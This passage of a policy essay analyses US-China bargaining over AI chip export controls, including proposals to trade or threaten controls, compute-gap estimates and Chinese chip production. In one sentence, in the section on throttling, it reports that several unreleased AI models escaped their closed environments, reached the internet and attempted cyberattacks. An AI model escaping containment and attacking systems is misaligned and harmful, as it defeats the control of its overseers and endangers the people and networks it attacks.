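Goldsmith doubts that this incentive could produce an enforceable agreement. A treaty would have to cover chips, data, know-how and the models themselves, and governments would have to monitor private companies in both countries. The same AI model can also serve harmless and harmful purposes, whereas a nuclear warhead's purpose is clear. Mallaby replied that an imperfect system would be better than none, and that governments could apply pressure through chip production and large data centers. His reply makes a deal on large training runs look more feasible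 than a ban on misuse, but it doesn't address Goldsmith's worry about speed. By Mallaby's count, the Non-Proliferation Treaty came 12 years after the founding of the International Atomic Energy Agency, and McGuire noted that China did not join the treaty until 1992.

### The threat of throttling

Salib and Goldstein want the United States and China to slow AI development together. They published their proposal in October 2026, after the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI called for slower development of the most capable models. Several unreleased models had recently escaped the closed environments where companies were running them, reached the internet and attempted cyberattacks.

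In *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* (2025), Goldstein and Salib called international collaboration the rational American response to China's progress. A month later, in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (2025), they proposed that the two governments jointly back the world's best AI laboratory. By October 2026 they still wanted cooperation, but they had concluded that Washington must be ready to threaten China to get it.

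They reason that China will refuse a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place, so the deal has to be mutual, and the United States should be prepared to threaten throttling to bring China into it. Such a refusal is plausible. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), a report in the state-run *Global Times*, quotes Chinese experts who see both sides of the American debate about slowing AI as attempts to contain China. State media have a strong incentive to present the debate that way, but Amodei's plan does combine a slowdown with continued export controls and an American lead, so the suspicion has some basis.

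A threat makes refusing a deal worse for China, and mutual terms make accepting it better, so a fairer deal needs a smaller threat. Suppose, with invented numbers, that China values an unrestricted race at 6, a mutual slowdown at 5, and a slowdown that keeps it in second place at 2. Without a threat, it will race. If Washington can throttle Chinese AI enough to reduce the value of racing to 4, China should accept the mutual slowdown but would still refuse second place, which it values at only 2.

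"Mutual" can mean at least two things, however. The United States stays ahead if both countries slow down by the same proportion, but China can catch up if both stop at the same level of capability. In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, an online discussion site, alesziegler argues that neither country is likely to accept a subordinate position, and that any deal to pause AI would need an equal ceiling. A common ceiling fits Goldstein and Salib's premise about second place better than a common rate does. It would also be much harder to persuade Washington to accept, since the United States would have to let its lead disappear.

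Washington could use chip controls to throttle China only if China still had access to American technology that could be cut off. McGuire complained of several loopholes that leave it such access. In the podcast he estimated that H200 sales could give China about as much computing power as it makes for itself in a year. He also said that a Chinese developer could legally train a model entirely on rented American computers, and that the administration had not updated the controls on chipmaking equipment. Closing all of these loopholes could hurt China. McGuire thought it possible that by 2027 or 2028 China would lack the computing power to train a leading model in a reasonable time if the United States did not provide much of it.

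Washington can't threaten to impose restrictions that are already in place. On November 16, 2026, the Commerce Department restricted exports to data centers that provide "significant volumes" of computing to companies in China and other countries under American arms embargoes, according to ChinaTechNews' *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026). The department didn't offer to withdraw the rule in return for a Chinese commitment on AI, so the rule put pressure on Beijing without giving it a way to avoid that pressure. It also left a later administration with less to threaten.

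Some writers doubt that a threat is necessary. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, argue that mutual restraint is already the rational choice for each country. Boris Babic and Brian Wong, writing in *Fortune* (2026), compare the situation to a stag hunt, a game in which two hunters must work together to catch a stag, but either can catch a rabbit alone. Both do best by cooperating, but a hunter who expects the other to leave will go after a rabbit.

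In the invented numbers above, the game would be a stag hunt if Beijing valued a mutual slowdown at 7 instead of 5. Beijing would then slow down without being threatened, as long as it believed that American companies were really slowing down too. A threat to throttle China might make that harder to believe. China's public calls for cooperation are consistent with a stag hunt but don't prove it.

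### What a promise costs and what a threat costs

When a promise works, the United States has to give something up. If China accepts Mallaby's trade, Chinese companies get more computing power and the American lead may shrink. If China refuses, Washington keeps the controls and loses little besides time.

If China agrees to slow down, the United States does not have to carry out its threat to restrict chips, though it still has to slow its own AI companies as part of the deal. If China refuses, Washington must either carry out the threat or show that it was bluffing. Carrying it out would reduce American companies' sales and give Chinese companies another reason to buy domestic chips. China could also retaliate. Stan (2026) reported in *China weighs response to new US AI chip curbs* that Beijing promised "necessary measures" after the November rule, as a deadline in a minerals deal approached.

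Under both proposals, China has to believe that complying will get it better treatment on chips. It won't restrict its open-weight models if it expects Washington to withhold the chips anyway, and it won't slow its AI companies if it expects throttling anyway. China could easily come to expect throttling, because McGuire and Anthropic want tighter controls whether or not China agrees to anything. Their position makes the threat to tighten controls more believable, but it makes a promise to hold off if China complies less believable.

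Whether a move is a promise or a threat also depends on what China already has. Before January 2026, Washington could have offered to consider H200 sales in return for a safety commitment. It then opened the way to those sales without asking for one. To bargain with the H200 now, an administration would have to threaten to stop the sales and, if Beijing refused, face the consequences of carrying out the threat.

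### Which proposal is closer to the weapons model?

Throttling is closer to the Cold War cases in its timing. The United States had not built most of Safeguard when it negotiated the ABM Treaty, and NATO announced its new missiles four years before the first ones arrived, so Moscow could try to prevent a future threat by agreeing to limits. A warning that the United States will tighten its controls on a certain date unless China accepts a pacing deal would work similarly. The exchange would also be similar, because each country would restrain its own AI development in return for the other's restraint.

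Mallaby proposes bargaining with controls that have been in force since 2022. The INF Treaty is a partial precedent because the United States gave up missiles it had already deployed. However, it scrapped those missiles rather than handing them to the Soviet Union.

NATO's 1979 decision came with an offer to limit its own missiles. The equivalent in Goldstein and Salib's plan is that American AI would slow down too, but the US government has shown no wish to offer that. In September 2026, House Speaker Mike Johnson said that the country could not have a moratorium on AI development without losing its edge over China, according to the *Global Times* report. Vagle (2026), in *Fear of China’s AI Is the New Missile Gap*, replies that such arguments misread Beijing's capabilities and that the United States could slow down without letting China win. If so, Washington could safely make the offer.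 Until it does, throttling would be a sanction without a pacing deal.

Current policy isn't building the leverage that either proposal would need. In *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on December 2, 2026, Rhodium Group describes a choice between a transactional approach to China and robust enforcement of the controls, and expects something in between. That would weaken Washington's position in later bargaining, because allowing sales without conditions leaves it less relief to offer, and tolerating loopholes makes its threats to tighten the controls harder to believe.

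## How fast a control loses value as China builds its own chips

Mallaby's offer and Goldstein and Salib's threat both depend on China being short of AI chips. If Chinese factories could make enough good ones, China would have no reason to bargain for relief or fear throttling. The available estimates mostly suggest that the controls will gain value through 2027, because American computing power is growing faster than Chinese chip production. But China has spent heavily on making its own chips, and the controls may be losing value every year by the 2030s.

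### What a denied transfer is worth

At any given time, the value of a control as a bargaining chip is the computing power China could have with the denied transfer, minus what it can have without it:

value of the control = Chinese computing power with relief − Chinese computing power without relief

Suppose, with invented numbers, that Chinese companies can get 10 units of computing power on their own and would have 30 if they could also buy freely from Nvidia. Lifting the control would then give them 20 more units, and China should refuse any deal that requires it to give up more than those 20 units are worth to it.

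A chip control loses bargaining value as Chinese chip factories improve. Soviet missile production didn't reduce the bargaining value of the Pershing II in the same way, because Moscow wanted that missile gone for what it could hit.

Chinese chip production reduces the control's value only to the extent that Chinese chips replace American ones instead of adding to them. Suppose Chinese companies have the money and electricity for 30 units. If they learn to make 20 at home, they need only 10 from Nvidia, and the control is worth 10, half what it was. But suppose they would buy 20 units from Nvidia however many they made themselves. Then they would have 40 units if the control were lifted and 20 if it weren't, so the control would still be worth 20.

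If relief from export controls covered Nvidia's latest chips, China would gain more from it with each new generation. Nvidia says that its new Rubin chips deliver 5.4 times the performance per megawatt of the previous generation, Blackwell, and Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power, says another generation is due in 2028. An offer limited to one model would lose value quickly. The H200 is older than Blackwell, and *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026), a *Global Times* report, cites the Chinese telecom analyst Ma Jihua, who sees domestic chips closing in on it.

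Diversion also lowers a control's bargaining value, because China won't make concessions for chips it is already getting in spite of the control. In *No Red Flags*, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) estimate that the restricted Nvidia chips that have ended up in China use more than 1.5 gigawatts of electricity. Better enforcement could therefore raise the value of a control, probably faster than a new Chinese factory could lower it.

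### Four versions of 2030

Rhodium Group, a research firm, has estimated how the compute gap would change under two American policies. The compute gap is the ratio of AI computing power installed in the United States to that available to Chinese firms. Under a transactional policy, Chinese companies could rent American chips through the big US cloud providers. Under strict enforcement, Washington would police remote access, stop smuggling and withdraw the H200 licenses. Rhodium gives two estimates for 2030 under each policy, one assuming Chinese chip production grows slowly and the other assuming it grows fast.

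| | Compute gap, strict enforcement | Compute gap, transactional policy | Chinese computing power as a share of American, strict enforcement | The same share, transactional policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 12x | 7x | 8% | 14% |
| 2030, slow Chinese growth | 17x | 5x | 6% | 20% |
| 2030, fast Chinese growth | 5x | 3x | 20% | 33% |

If the United States has 17 times as much computing power as China, China has one seventeenth as much as the United States, or about 6 percent.

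The difference between the two policies gives a rough value for the controls. Relief multiplies Chinese computing power in 2030 by 3.4 if Chinese production grows slowly, but by only 1.7 if production grows fast. Measured as a share of American computing power, however, the gain is almost the same, about 14 percentage points in the slow case and 13 in the fast one.

These sums use the same American total under both policies, which is probably not quite right. American cloud companies might build more data centers if they could rent to Chinese customers. If chips were scarce, Chinese firms might instead use some of the American supply. Rented chips in American data centers would also count on both sides of the ratio. If the American total were 10 percent larger under the transactional policy, relief would multiply Chinese computing power by 3.7 in the slow case and 1.8 in the fast one, and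 the gains would be 16 and 17 points. If it were 10 percent smaller, the multiples would be 3.1 and 1.5, and the gains 12 and 10 points. In every version, fast Chinese growth roughly halves the multiple. The one-point difference between the gains of 14 and 13 points, calculated with equal American totals, is too small to mean anything.

Whether substitution halves the value of the controls or leaves it unchanged depends on what China wants the chips for. A company that runs a finished model for its customers can serve about twice as many with twice the chips, so it cares about the number of chips that relief would add, which barely changes. Research benefits less from each additional chip as the total grows. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, estimates that a leading American AI company with about 3.5 times the computing power of a Chinese counterpart might do research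 1.9 times as fast, which is roughly a square-root relationship. If the same relationship held within China, relief would make Chinese AI research about 1.8 times as fast in the slow case and 1.3 times as fast in the fast case. Fast growth in Chinese production would therefore take away much of what the United States can offer for research.

These comparisons are between different versions of the same year, so they don't yet show depreciation. That requires comparing 2027 with 2030. In 2027 the difference between the policies is 6 points of American computing power, and relief multiplies the Chinese total by 1.7. In 2030 the difference is 13 or 14 points, and the multiple is 1.7 or 3.4. The controls don't lose value over those three years by either measure, even if Chinese factories do well.

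That result is less reassuring for Washington than it sounds. The compute gap counts all the computing power available to firms, including chips accumulated over several years. By 2030 the transactional policy would have been adding to China's stock for some time, whereas a deal signed in 2030 would only begin to add to it then. Rhodium's numbers are therefore a better guide to what China would gain from early relief than to what Washington could get for the controls if it kept them until 2030.

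China would also compare an offer of relief with what it expected to happen without a deal, and it may not expect strict enforcement. Under the mixed policy that Rhodium considers most likely, China's computing power would be more than 6 percent of America's even without a deal, and relief would add less than 14 percentage points.

### What Chinese factories can make

Rhodium finds that the growth of Chinese chip production becomes the dominant variable toward 2030 if enforcement is strict. So far that production is small. McGuire's figure of about 2 percent of American output in 2026 is close to several others, once one allows for what each of them counts:

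- Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce less than 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. This includes chips that Huawei builds with stockpiled and smuggled foreign memory.
- An analysis from the Council on Foreign Relations, where McGuire works, puts Huawei at 5 percent of Nvidia's computing power in 2025, 4 percent in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. It deliberately assumes very high Huawei output, rising from 800,000 chips to 4 million.
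- Bresnick (2026), in *U.S. Semiconductors and China’s AI Military Ambitions*, counts only the 750,000 of its newest chips that Huawei will reportedly make in 2026, and puts them at less than 1 percent of the capacity that its American competitors produce.

Nvidia is the largest American supplier but not the only one. If it accounted for half to two-thirds of American production, Epoch's ceiling of 4 percent would fall to between 2 and 3 percent of total American production, close to McGuire's figure. Including other Chinese companies, such as Cambricon, would raise that 2 to 3 percent.

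The Council's forecast is the most relevant to how fast the control loses value. Huawei would make five times as many chips in 2027 as in 2025, but its output relative to Nvidia's would fall by more than half. If that's right, China could build factories as fast as anyone thinks possible and still depend more on American chips in 2027 than it did before. However, the forecast depends as much on Nvidia's growth as on Huawei's difficulties, so a slump in American demand for AI would make it wrong.

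China's share is well above 2 percent when measured by all the computing power it can use. Rhodium starts from a compute gap of 6x, which would give Chinese firms about 17 percent of the American total, and Parrack puts the American advantage at 9 to 1, or 11 percent. One year's production isn't strictly comparable with a stock of chips from several years, but that can't fully explain such a large difference. Much of the computing power available to Chinese firms must come from American chips that they bought legally, smuggled in or rented abroad. Chinese chips have replaced only a small part of this so far.

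Forecasts of Chinese production have a poor record, partly because Huawei's suppliers are hard to trace. Internal US government sources estimated that Huawei could make 200,000 AI chips in 2025, while others thought it could make 700,000 or more. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* attributes much of the difference to processor parts that Huawei got from TSMC by using two little-known Chinese design firms as fronts. The higher estimates included those parts, so they counted diverted foreign components as Chinese production.

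### The shortage of memory

Huawei's main manufacturer in China is Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC). In an older forecast, SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm, expected SMIC's capacity for advanced chips to grow from 45,000 silicon wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. Huawei would need no more than 20,000 of those for its AI processors, so SMIC would no longer be the bottleneck. SMIC reported total capacity of about 1.12 million wafers a month in September 2026, up a tenth from a year earlier, but it was counting smaller wafers and all kinds of chips, so the figure is little help in estimating AI chip production.

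SMIC still can't make the best chips. The Council on Foreign Relations finds that controls on chipmaking equipment have kept it at the 7-nanometer generation, which its leading competitors have moved past. Xiang Ligang, a telecom expert quoted by Tao, also says the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto wafers, remain a bottleneck.

The more urgent problem is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which Epoch calls the binding constraint on Huawei's production. ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), China's largest maker of conventional computer memory, now plans limited production of HBM3E, an advanced type of HBM. According to Reuters' *China’s CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026), only 20 to 30 percent of its output is usable, compared with about 70 percent at the South Korean market leader, SK Hynix. In tests, CXMT's chips performed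 more like SK Hynix's previous generation.

A company wouldn't normally start production with such poor results, but CXMT is doing so because Chinese AI chipmakers are desperate for memory. They have been buying it through unofficial channels at several times the usual price, and Huawei and three of its competitors have raised their AI chip prices by 20 to 50 percent. In late November, Downing (2026) reported in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* that no Chinese manufacturer was making high-bandwidth memory in volume yet, though Huawei was shipping its own without saying who made it.

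Memory could be a temporary problem for China. CXMT began work on HBM3E as early as 2024 and already has a second version that should improve its yields. If its yields matched SK Hynix's, the same production line would produce two or three times as much usable memory, and Huawei could make many more chips without a new processor factory. That would move China toward Rhodium's fast case. It could happen suddenly, and outsiders might not notice for months.

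Sales figures can make Chinese progress look greater than it is, because customers who can't buy American chips have to buy Chinese ones or go without. Huawei expects its AI chip revenue to reach about $12 billion in 2026, up from $7.5 billion in 2025, while Nvidia's share of the Chinese market has fallen to about zero, Tom's Hardware reported. Some of Huawei's growth may come from higher prices. Morgan Stanley expects Chinese suppliers to meet 86 percent of China's AI chip demand by 2030, according to The AI Track's *Huawei Could Take 60% of China’s AI Chip Market*. Huawei and its domestic competitors could supply nearly the whole market and still leave Chinese AI companies with much less computing power than they want. Relief from the controls would then still be worth a lot to those companies.

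### Training and running models on Chinese chips

Chinese chips are further along at running AI models than at training them. Chen Jing of the Technology and Strategy Research Institute told the *Global Times* that Huawei and Cambricon chips could already handle many of the tasks Chinese companies would want the H200 for, whose main strength is running large language models. Open-source software now lets developers run DeepSeek's V4-Pro model on several Huawei systems.

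China has also made some progress on training. Bresnick notes that the startup Zhipu AI has released a model trained on Chinese chips. But ByteDance and Alibaba, which have much more money, still train their models on advanced American chips in foreign data centers. Huawei planned to launch a training chip, the Ascend 950DT, at the end of 2026. The version it was already making, the 950PR, trails the H200 in both computing power and memory speed, according to The AI Track.

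If this continues, the controls will lose value unevenly. An offer of chips for running models could become nearly worthless while an offer of chips for training remained attractive. That would be a problem for Washington, because the chips China wanted most would also help it most to catch up.

Chinese models have stayed much closer to American ones than the difference in computing power might suggest. McGuire put the lag at eight months in May 2026, and Brookings says "several months or more." In November, Ahmed (2026) wrote in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the lag could reach nine months. The state-run *Global Times*, even though it usually presents the controls as futile, cited a CNBC report that the gap could widen through 2027, as China loses access to Nvidia chips and American companies make it harder to copy their models' answers. Xiang said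 the gap could last "for quite some time."

The lag between Chinese and American models is a poor measure of what the controls are worth, because Chinese developers can shorten it by copying American models, which takes far less computing power than developing the same abilities from scratch. If American companies stopped the copying, Chinese models would fall further behind even with the same chips. China would then have to do more of its own research, and would probably want American chips more than before.

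### Weapons lose value too

Missiles can lose their value too. The Soviet Union could have responded to Safeguard, the American missile defense system, by adding warheads and decoys until the interceptors ran out. That would have been a kind of substitution, since Moscow would have restored for itself what the defense had taken away. The United States closed its only completed Safeguard site in 1976, within months of finishing it. If Washington had held out until then for a better treaty, it would have been bargaining with a system it no longer wanted.

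Weapons and chip controls thus differ partly in degree, but the difference remains. Extra warheads and decoys would have cost the Soviet Union money and been useful only against American defenses. Once the ABM Treaty limited those defenses, Moscow had less reason to build the extra weapons. A Chinese chip industry earns money, gets better with practice and can sell abroad. China would want it with or without a deal, so easing the controls wouldn't stop China from replacing foreign chips with its own. Bresnick argues that strict controls now do little to speed up that shift either, because Beijing already plans for a cutoff.

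The United States has two advantages that it lacked with missiles. It doesn't have to pay for upgrades, because Nvidia develops better chips for its other customers, which raises the value of the controls. It can also slow China's shift to its own chips. *Back to the Future* calls the controls on chipmaking equipment "foundational" because they hold back China's own production, and contrasts them with "transactional" controls that Washington imposes or lifts to bargain. Selling China a batch of AI chips uses up some American leverage once, but selling it the machines to make them would reduce the value of every chip control from then on. A government that wanted to keep bargaining would therefore trade access to the chips and keep its controls on the machines.

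How Washington sets the limit also affects how fast a control loses value. The Biden administration set a fixed ceiling on what China could buy, which Rhodium calls a "freeze-in-place" approach. Once Chinese chips reach that ceiling, permission to buy American chips just below it is no longer worth much. The alternative is a "sliding scale," on which the United States allows sales of better chips as Chinese chips improve, so that Nvidia can keep competing with Huawei. That would keep American chips attractive, but the United States would be easing its controls without getting anything in return. China could gain access to better American chips just by improving its own, which, as Rhodium points out, gives it another reason to support Huawei.

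### When to sell

A bargaining chip that is losing value is usually best traded early, but the other side often does best by waiting. Suppose the controls deny China 20 units of computing power this year, 15 next year, then 10, then 5, then none. Lifting them now would give China 50 units over the four years, while lifting them in two years would give it only 15. Washington would lose most of its leverage by delaying, while China would go without 35 units but might avoid making any concession. China would wait if the concession seemed worse than going without those 35 units.

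Washington quickly gave up its ban on H20 sales, which lasted from April to July 2025. Officials then said for the first time that the ban had been a bargaining chip all along, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked its removal to Chinese exports of rare earth magnets. Bessent had earlier told the Senate that there would be no such exchange. The ban can't have lost much value in three months, so if Washington traded it away, it did so early, but it got minerals and no commitment on AI.

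The invented example assumes that the value falls every year, which doesn't fit the forecasts for the next year or so. If Huawei falls further behind Nvidia in 2027, China will lose more by waiting through 2027 than it did in 2026, and Washington can afford to hold out for better terms. The risk for Washington is that it will misjudge when this ends. Beijing knows more about the yields at CXMT and SMIC than American analysts do, so it may see the turning point coming first. A Chinese refusal to bargain could mean that its factories are doing better than anyone outside realizes. (It could also be a bluff.)

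All of this assumes that a unit of computing power is worth the same in 2027 as in 2030. That would be badly wrong if AI systems soon become able to build their own successors without human help, which researchers call full recursive self-improvement. Rhodium describes a dispute over whether this would give the leading country a decisive advantage or have effects that build up gradually. Anthropic expects a decisive advantage and warns that the opportunity to lock in an American lead may not last long. Jensen Huang expects gradual effects and sees self-improvement as another step in the ordinary development of AI.

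If Huang is right, China can wait, because a few years with fewer chips would slow it down, but its own industry would then make up the shortage. Most of the value of relief from the controls would come in the next few years if Anthropic is right, so how fast the controls lose value would hardly matter.

Parrack argues that computing power should become more valuable even without a single decisive moment. When AI does more of the research, a company with more chips can run more AI researchers as well as more experiments. On this view, a control can become more valuable even while it withholds fewer chips, because each chip does more to speed up research.

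That should make China more eager to buy but the United States less willing to sell. Parrack calculates that with a 9 to 1 advantage, the United States could match a China that put half its computing power into AI research and still have about 17 times as much as China left for everything else. With Rhodium's figures for 2030 and slow Chinese growth, the same calculation gives about 33 times as much under strict enforcement and 9 times as much under the transactional policy. With fast growth, the results fall to 9 and 5 times. Even 5 times as much is a comfortable margin in theory, but American computing power belongs to several competing companies, and Parrack considers the objection that China might pool its computing power while the United States could not.

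The belief that AI is about to improve itself therefore doesn't settle whether to trade, because it means that China should be willing to concede more and that the United States should demand more. In a short race, testing methods or an incident hotline would be too little to justify a large increase in Chinese computing power. In a long race, Washington could accept less, but China would have less reason to offer anything because it could wait for its own factories.

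## Whether China will accept the chips it is offered

When the United States destroyed its Pershing II missiles, the Soviet Union became safer regardless of what the Soviets did. An export license only allows an American company to sell chips, so China gains computing power only if its own government lets Chinese companies buy them. Since the summer of 2025, that government has mostly refused.

### From the H20 to the H200

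The H20 earned Nvidia $12 billion to $15 billion in 2024, according to Brookings. The ban of April 2025 forced the company to take a $5.5 billion charge on chips it could no longer sell in China. When the administration reversed the ban in July, Commerce Secretary Lutnick said on CNBC that the United States should sell China enough for its developers to "get addicted to the American technology stack." His remark gave Beijing a strong argument against buying the chips, because it presented dependence as the purpose of the sales.

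In August, President Trump confirmed that Nvidia and AMD would pay the US government 15 percent of their sales in China in return for export licenses. Chatham House's *Trump’s AI chip deal with Nvidia and AMD sets a dangerous precedent* (2025) objected that a chip is either too dangerous to sell or it isn't, and that a levy doesn't make it safer. The arrangement was also an odd way to bargain with China, because Nvidia and AMD paid for the licenses while China took on no obligation, not even to buy the chips.

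Chinese officials were already discouraging purchases. *U.S.-China chip war* (Gordon, 2025) reports that regulators summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20 contained security risks, and that officials warned companies in government-related work against using Nvidia's chips. A social media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV said the chip was neither advanced nor safe. The authorities later told AI companies not to buy the H20, and Nvidia stopped making it.

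On December 8, 2025, Trump improved the offer by offering to let approved Chinese companies buy the H200, with the US government taking 25 percent. *Rolling Back Export Controls, U.S. Offers China Powerful AI Chips* (2025), a brief from FDD, a Washington think tank that opposed the decision, describes the H200 as nearly six times as powerful as the H20. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, so the arrangement routes them through the United States, which collects the 25 percent as an import tariff before they go on to China.

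By May 2026 Washington had approved about ten buyers, including Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, but as of mid-May none had bought an H200. Trump said after the Beijing summit that this was "because they chose not to." Colette Kress, Nvidia's chief financial officer, told investors that month that she didn't know whether China would allow any imports.

### What China has let in

Beijing relented a little in July, when officials told Alibaba, ByteDance and the AI developer DeepSeek that they could buy some H200s if they explained how many they needed and why. The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026) reports that the total might stay below 200,000, while a single data center can use more than 400,000 of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. A week later Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's BIS, told a House committee that shipments so far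 were "trivial," as Quaggin (2026) reported in *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*.

By August, ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 Nvidia H200 chips, though American licenses allowed each company up to 100,000, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*. China's main planning agency was approving purchases one at a time, and regulators wanted companies to keep most of their chips in Hong Kong, which doesn't have the data centers or the power to run them. In early November, about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026).

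On November 17 Kress told investors that Nvidia had stopped shipping licensed chips from the H200's generation to China, after selling $2.4 billion of them there in the quarter that ended on October 25. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) notes that Kress gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. Beijing's restrictions are the obvious explanation, but the remote access rules that Washington had issued the day before, or Nvidia's own reasons, may also have played a part.

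With sales of $2.4 billion, Nvidia briefly recovered most of the business it had from the H20 in 2024, which averaged $3 billion to $3.75 billion a quarter. Brookings wrote in June that China's authorities would not let companies use American chips even if the companies wanted to, but this claim turned out to be too strong.

The sales were still small compared with what Washington had permitted. If Nvidia charged $25,000 to $40,000 per H200, which is a guess, $2.4 billion in sales came to 60,000 to 96,000 chips. Ten licenses for 100,000 chips each would have allowed a million, and even the reported Chinese ceiling of 200,000 would have used only a fifth of that. The value of relief to China therefore depends on how many chips Beijing would admit, which may be far fewer than Washington would allow.

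### Why Beijing holds back

Beijing has explained little of this in public. When reporters asked about the July decision, a Chinese embassy spokesman said China favored cooperation and opposed the "weaponisation" of technology. Outsiders have proposed at least five reasons for the refusal, which they have to judge mainly by what the government permits and forbids.

Of the explanations for China's limits on Nvidia chips, protecting Chinese chipmakers has the most evidence. *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) reports that buyers have to explain why a Chinese chip won't do. Officials would let companies train models on the H200 but want them to favor Chinese processors for running them. A Hong Kong report, now財經's *中國傳准輝達H200晶片進口 字節騰訊各獲1萬枚*, says the reason for keeping H200s offshore is to support mainland chipmakers. These rules leave Huawei the customers it can serve and use Nvidia to meet the remaining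 demand. Analysts quoted by Feng call this a "middle-ground solution" that gives Chinese manufacturers more time.

China agreed to open its payments market to foreign networks after losing a World Trade Organization case over bank cards in 2012, but it kept protecting that market. Mastercard didn't process its first domestic payment there until 2024, and Visa is still waiting for a license. China might similarly keep protecting its chip market after promising to admit American AI chips.

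Distrust of American supply is a reasonable response to the H20 ban, but it only partly explains Beijing's reluctance to accept American chips. A chip that has arrived keeps working after a ban. If Beijing feared only that the United States would stop selling, it could have stocked up while sales were legal, but it left hundreds of thousands of chips in Hong Kong. The fear makes more sense for software, because companies that wrote all their programs for Nvidia's chips would have trouble switching when the supply ran out. That is roughly the dependence Lutnick hoped for. But this kind of distrust is hard to tell apart from a wish to protect Chinese chipmakers, since both are reasons to keep Chinese developers working on Chinese chips.

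China could not safely rely on imported chips that someone could disable remotely. Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia soon after White House science adviser Michael Kratsios suggested building location tracking into chips to catch smugglers. Nvidia replied that its processors "do not and should not have kill switches and back doors." The worry is sensible for a government network, but it is hard to reconcile with Beijing's willingness to let leading AI companies train models on the H200. It is also hard to reconcile with reports, which Brookings mentions, that institutions linked to China's military still try to get Nvidia chips. Still, features that would help Washington enforce the controls also make Beijing less likely to accept licensed chips.

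Confidence in Chinese chips can't fully explain why Beijing would stop companies from buying Nvidia's either, since a government sure that they would choose Huawei wouldn't need to intervene. Huawei says a new way of stacking chips will let it match the performance of TSMC's 1.4-nanometer generation by 2031. Officials may well believe that, but it is a forecast about the next decade. Feng quotes Shi Shenchang, a Shanghai export control lawyer, who thinks Beijing might allow the H200 in because Chinese chips are unlikely to fill the gap soon.

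Finally, Beijing may be holding out for something better. It discouraged purchases of the H20, and within months Washington offered a chip almost six times as powerful. Trump had said in August 2025 that he might allow sales of a weakened Blackwell. A Chinese negotiator could easily conclude that refusing one chip leads to a better offer. But the order of events is the only real evidence that Beijing is holding out, and chip controls did not come up at the May 2026 summit, which would have been a good opportunity to ask for Blackwell.

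Several of these reasons may be at work together. Washington could learn which matters most by changing its offer, because each reason predicts that a different change would lead China to buy more:

| Main reason for refusing | Change that should increase Chinese purchases |
|---|---|
| Protecting Chinese chipmakers | Limiting sales to chips for training, where Huawei has least to offer |
| Fear of a cutoff | Delivering a large number at once, with parts and software support |
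| Security | Letting Chinese engineers inspect the chips, and leaving out location tracking |
| Confidence in Chinese chips | None |
| Holding out for better chips | Offering Blackwell |

Some of these experiments would weaken the United States' bargaining position. If China accepted Blackwell chips, the United States would learn something about Chinese motives, but it would have given away much of what it wanted to bargain with.

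The November rules on remote access provide an easier test, although Nvidia's halt makes it somewhat less reliable. If Beijing responds by releasing more H200s from Hong Kong, its need for computing power probably outweighs its distrust. If it leaves them there, it is probably willing to let its AI companies fall behind, either to help its chipmakers or because it expects another ban.

### Companies that still want the chips

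While the H200s sat in Hong Kong, mainland buyers paid more and more for the few they could get. By the end of October 2026, unofficial sellers were asking more than 6 million yuan (roughly $900,000) for a server with eight of them, about three times the price a year earlier. Servers with Blackwell chips, which the controls still forbid, cost more than 20 million yuan.

Chinese companies have also tried to buy chips that need no license. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than three million RTX PRO 5500 graphics cards, a less powerful Nvidia product that complies with the controls, according to BNN Bloomberg's *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026). The $35 billion total probably overstates what they need. Nvidia may fill only 5 to 10 percent of the orders, according to Stan (2026) in *Nvidia blames "outdated" curbs as China orders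 $35bn of RTX PRO 5500s*, and customers who expect a shortage tend to order more than they want. Even 5 percent would be worth $1.75 billion. If Beijing lets these cards in freely and companies use them to run models, that will be evidence against the idea that it is reserving such work for Huawei.

Some of this demand comes from wanting to avoid Huawei. Brookings points out that Huawei competes with Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent in cloud computing and AI models, so any of them that bought all its chips from Huawei would depend on a rival. Ray Wang, an analyst quoted by Gordon in August 2025, expected the companies' needs to prevail over government guidance against buying, but he was mostly wrong about licensed chips.

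Chinese companies want the chips, so an offer to relax the controls has some value even if their government cares less about them. The companies can lobby, and their complaints about computing power seem to have contributed to the July decision. An unused license is also a kind of insurance, since Beijing could start buying if Huawei's next chips disappointed. But Chinese leaders are unlikely to accept limits on their AI industry in exchange for insurance they think Washington might cancel.

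A promise not to add new controls could appeal to Chinese officials more than an offer of chips. Trivium China's *Chip export controls absent from China-US summit* (2026) argues that they can tolerate the existing controls, which push companies toward Chinese chips, as long as Washington does not escalate dramatically. If China believed such a promise, it would benefit without importing anything, much as a rival benefits when the United States agrees not to deploy a missile.

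### Memory and machines

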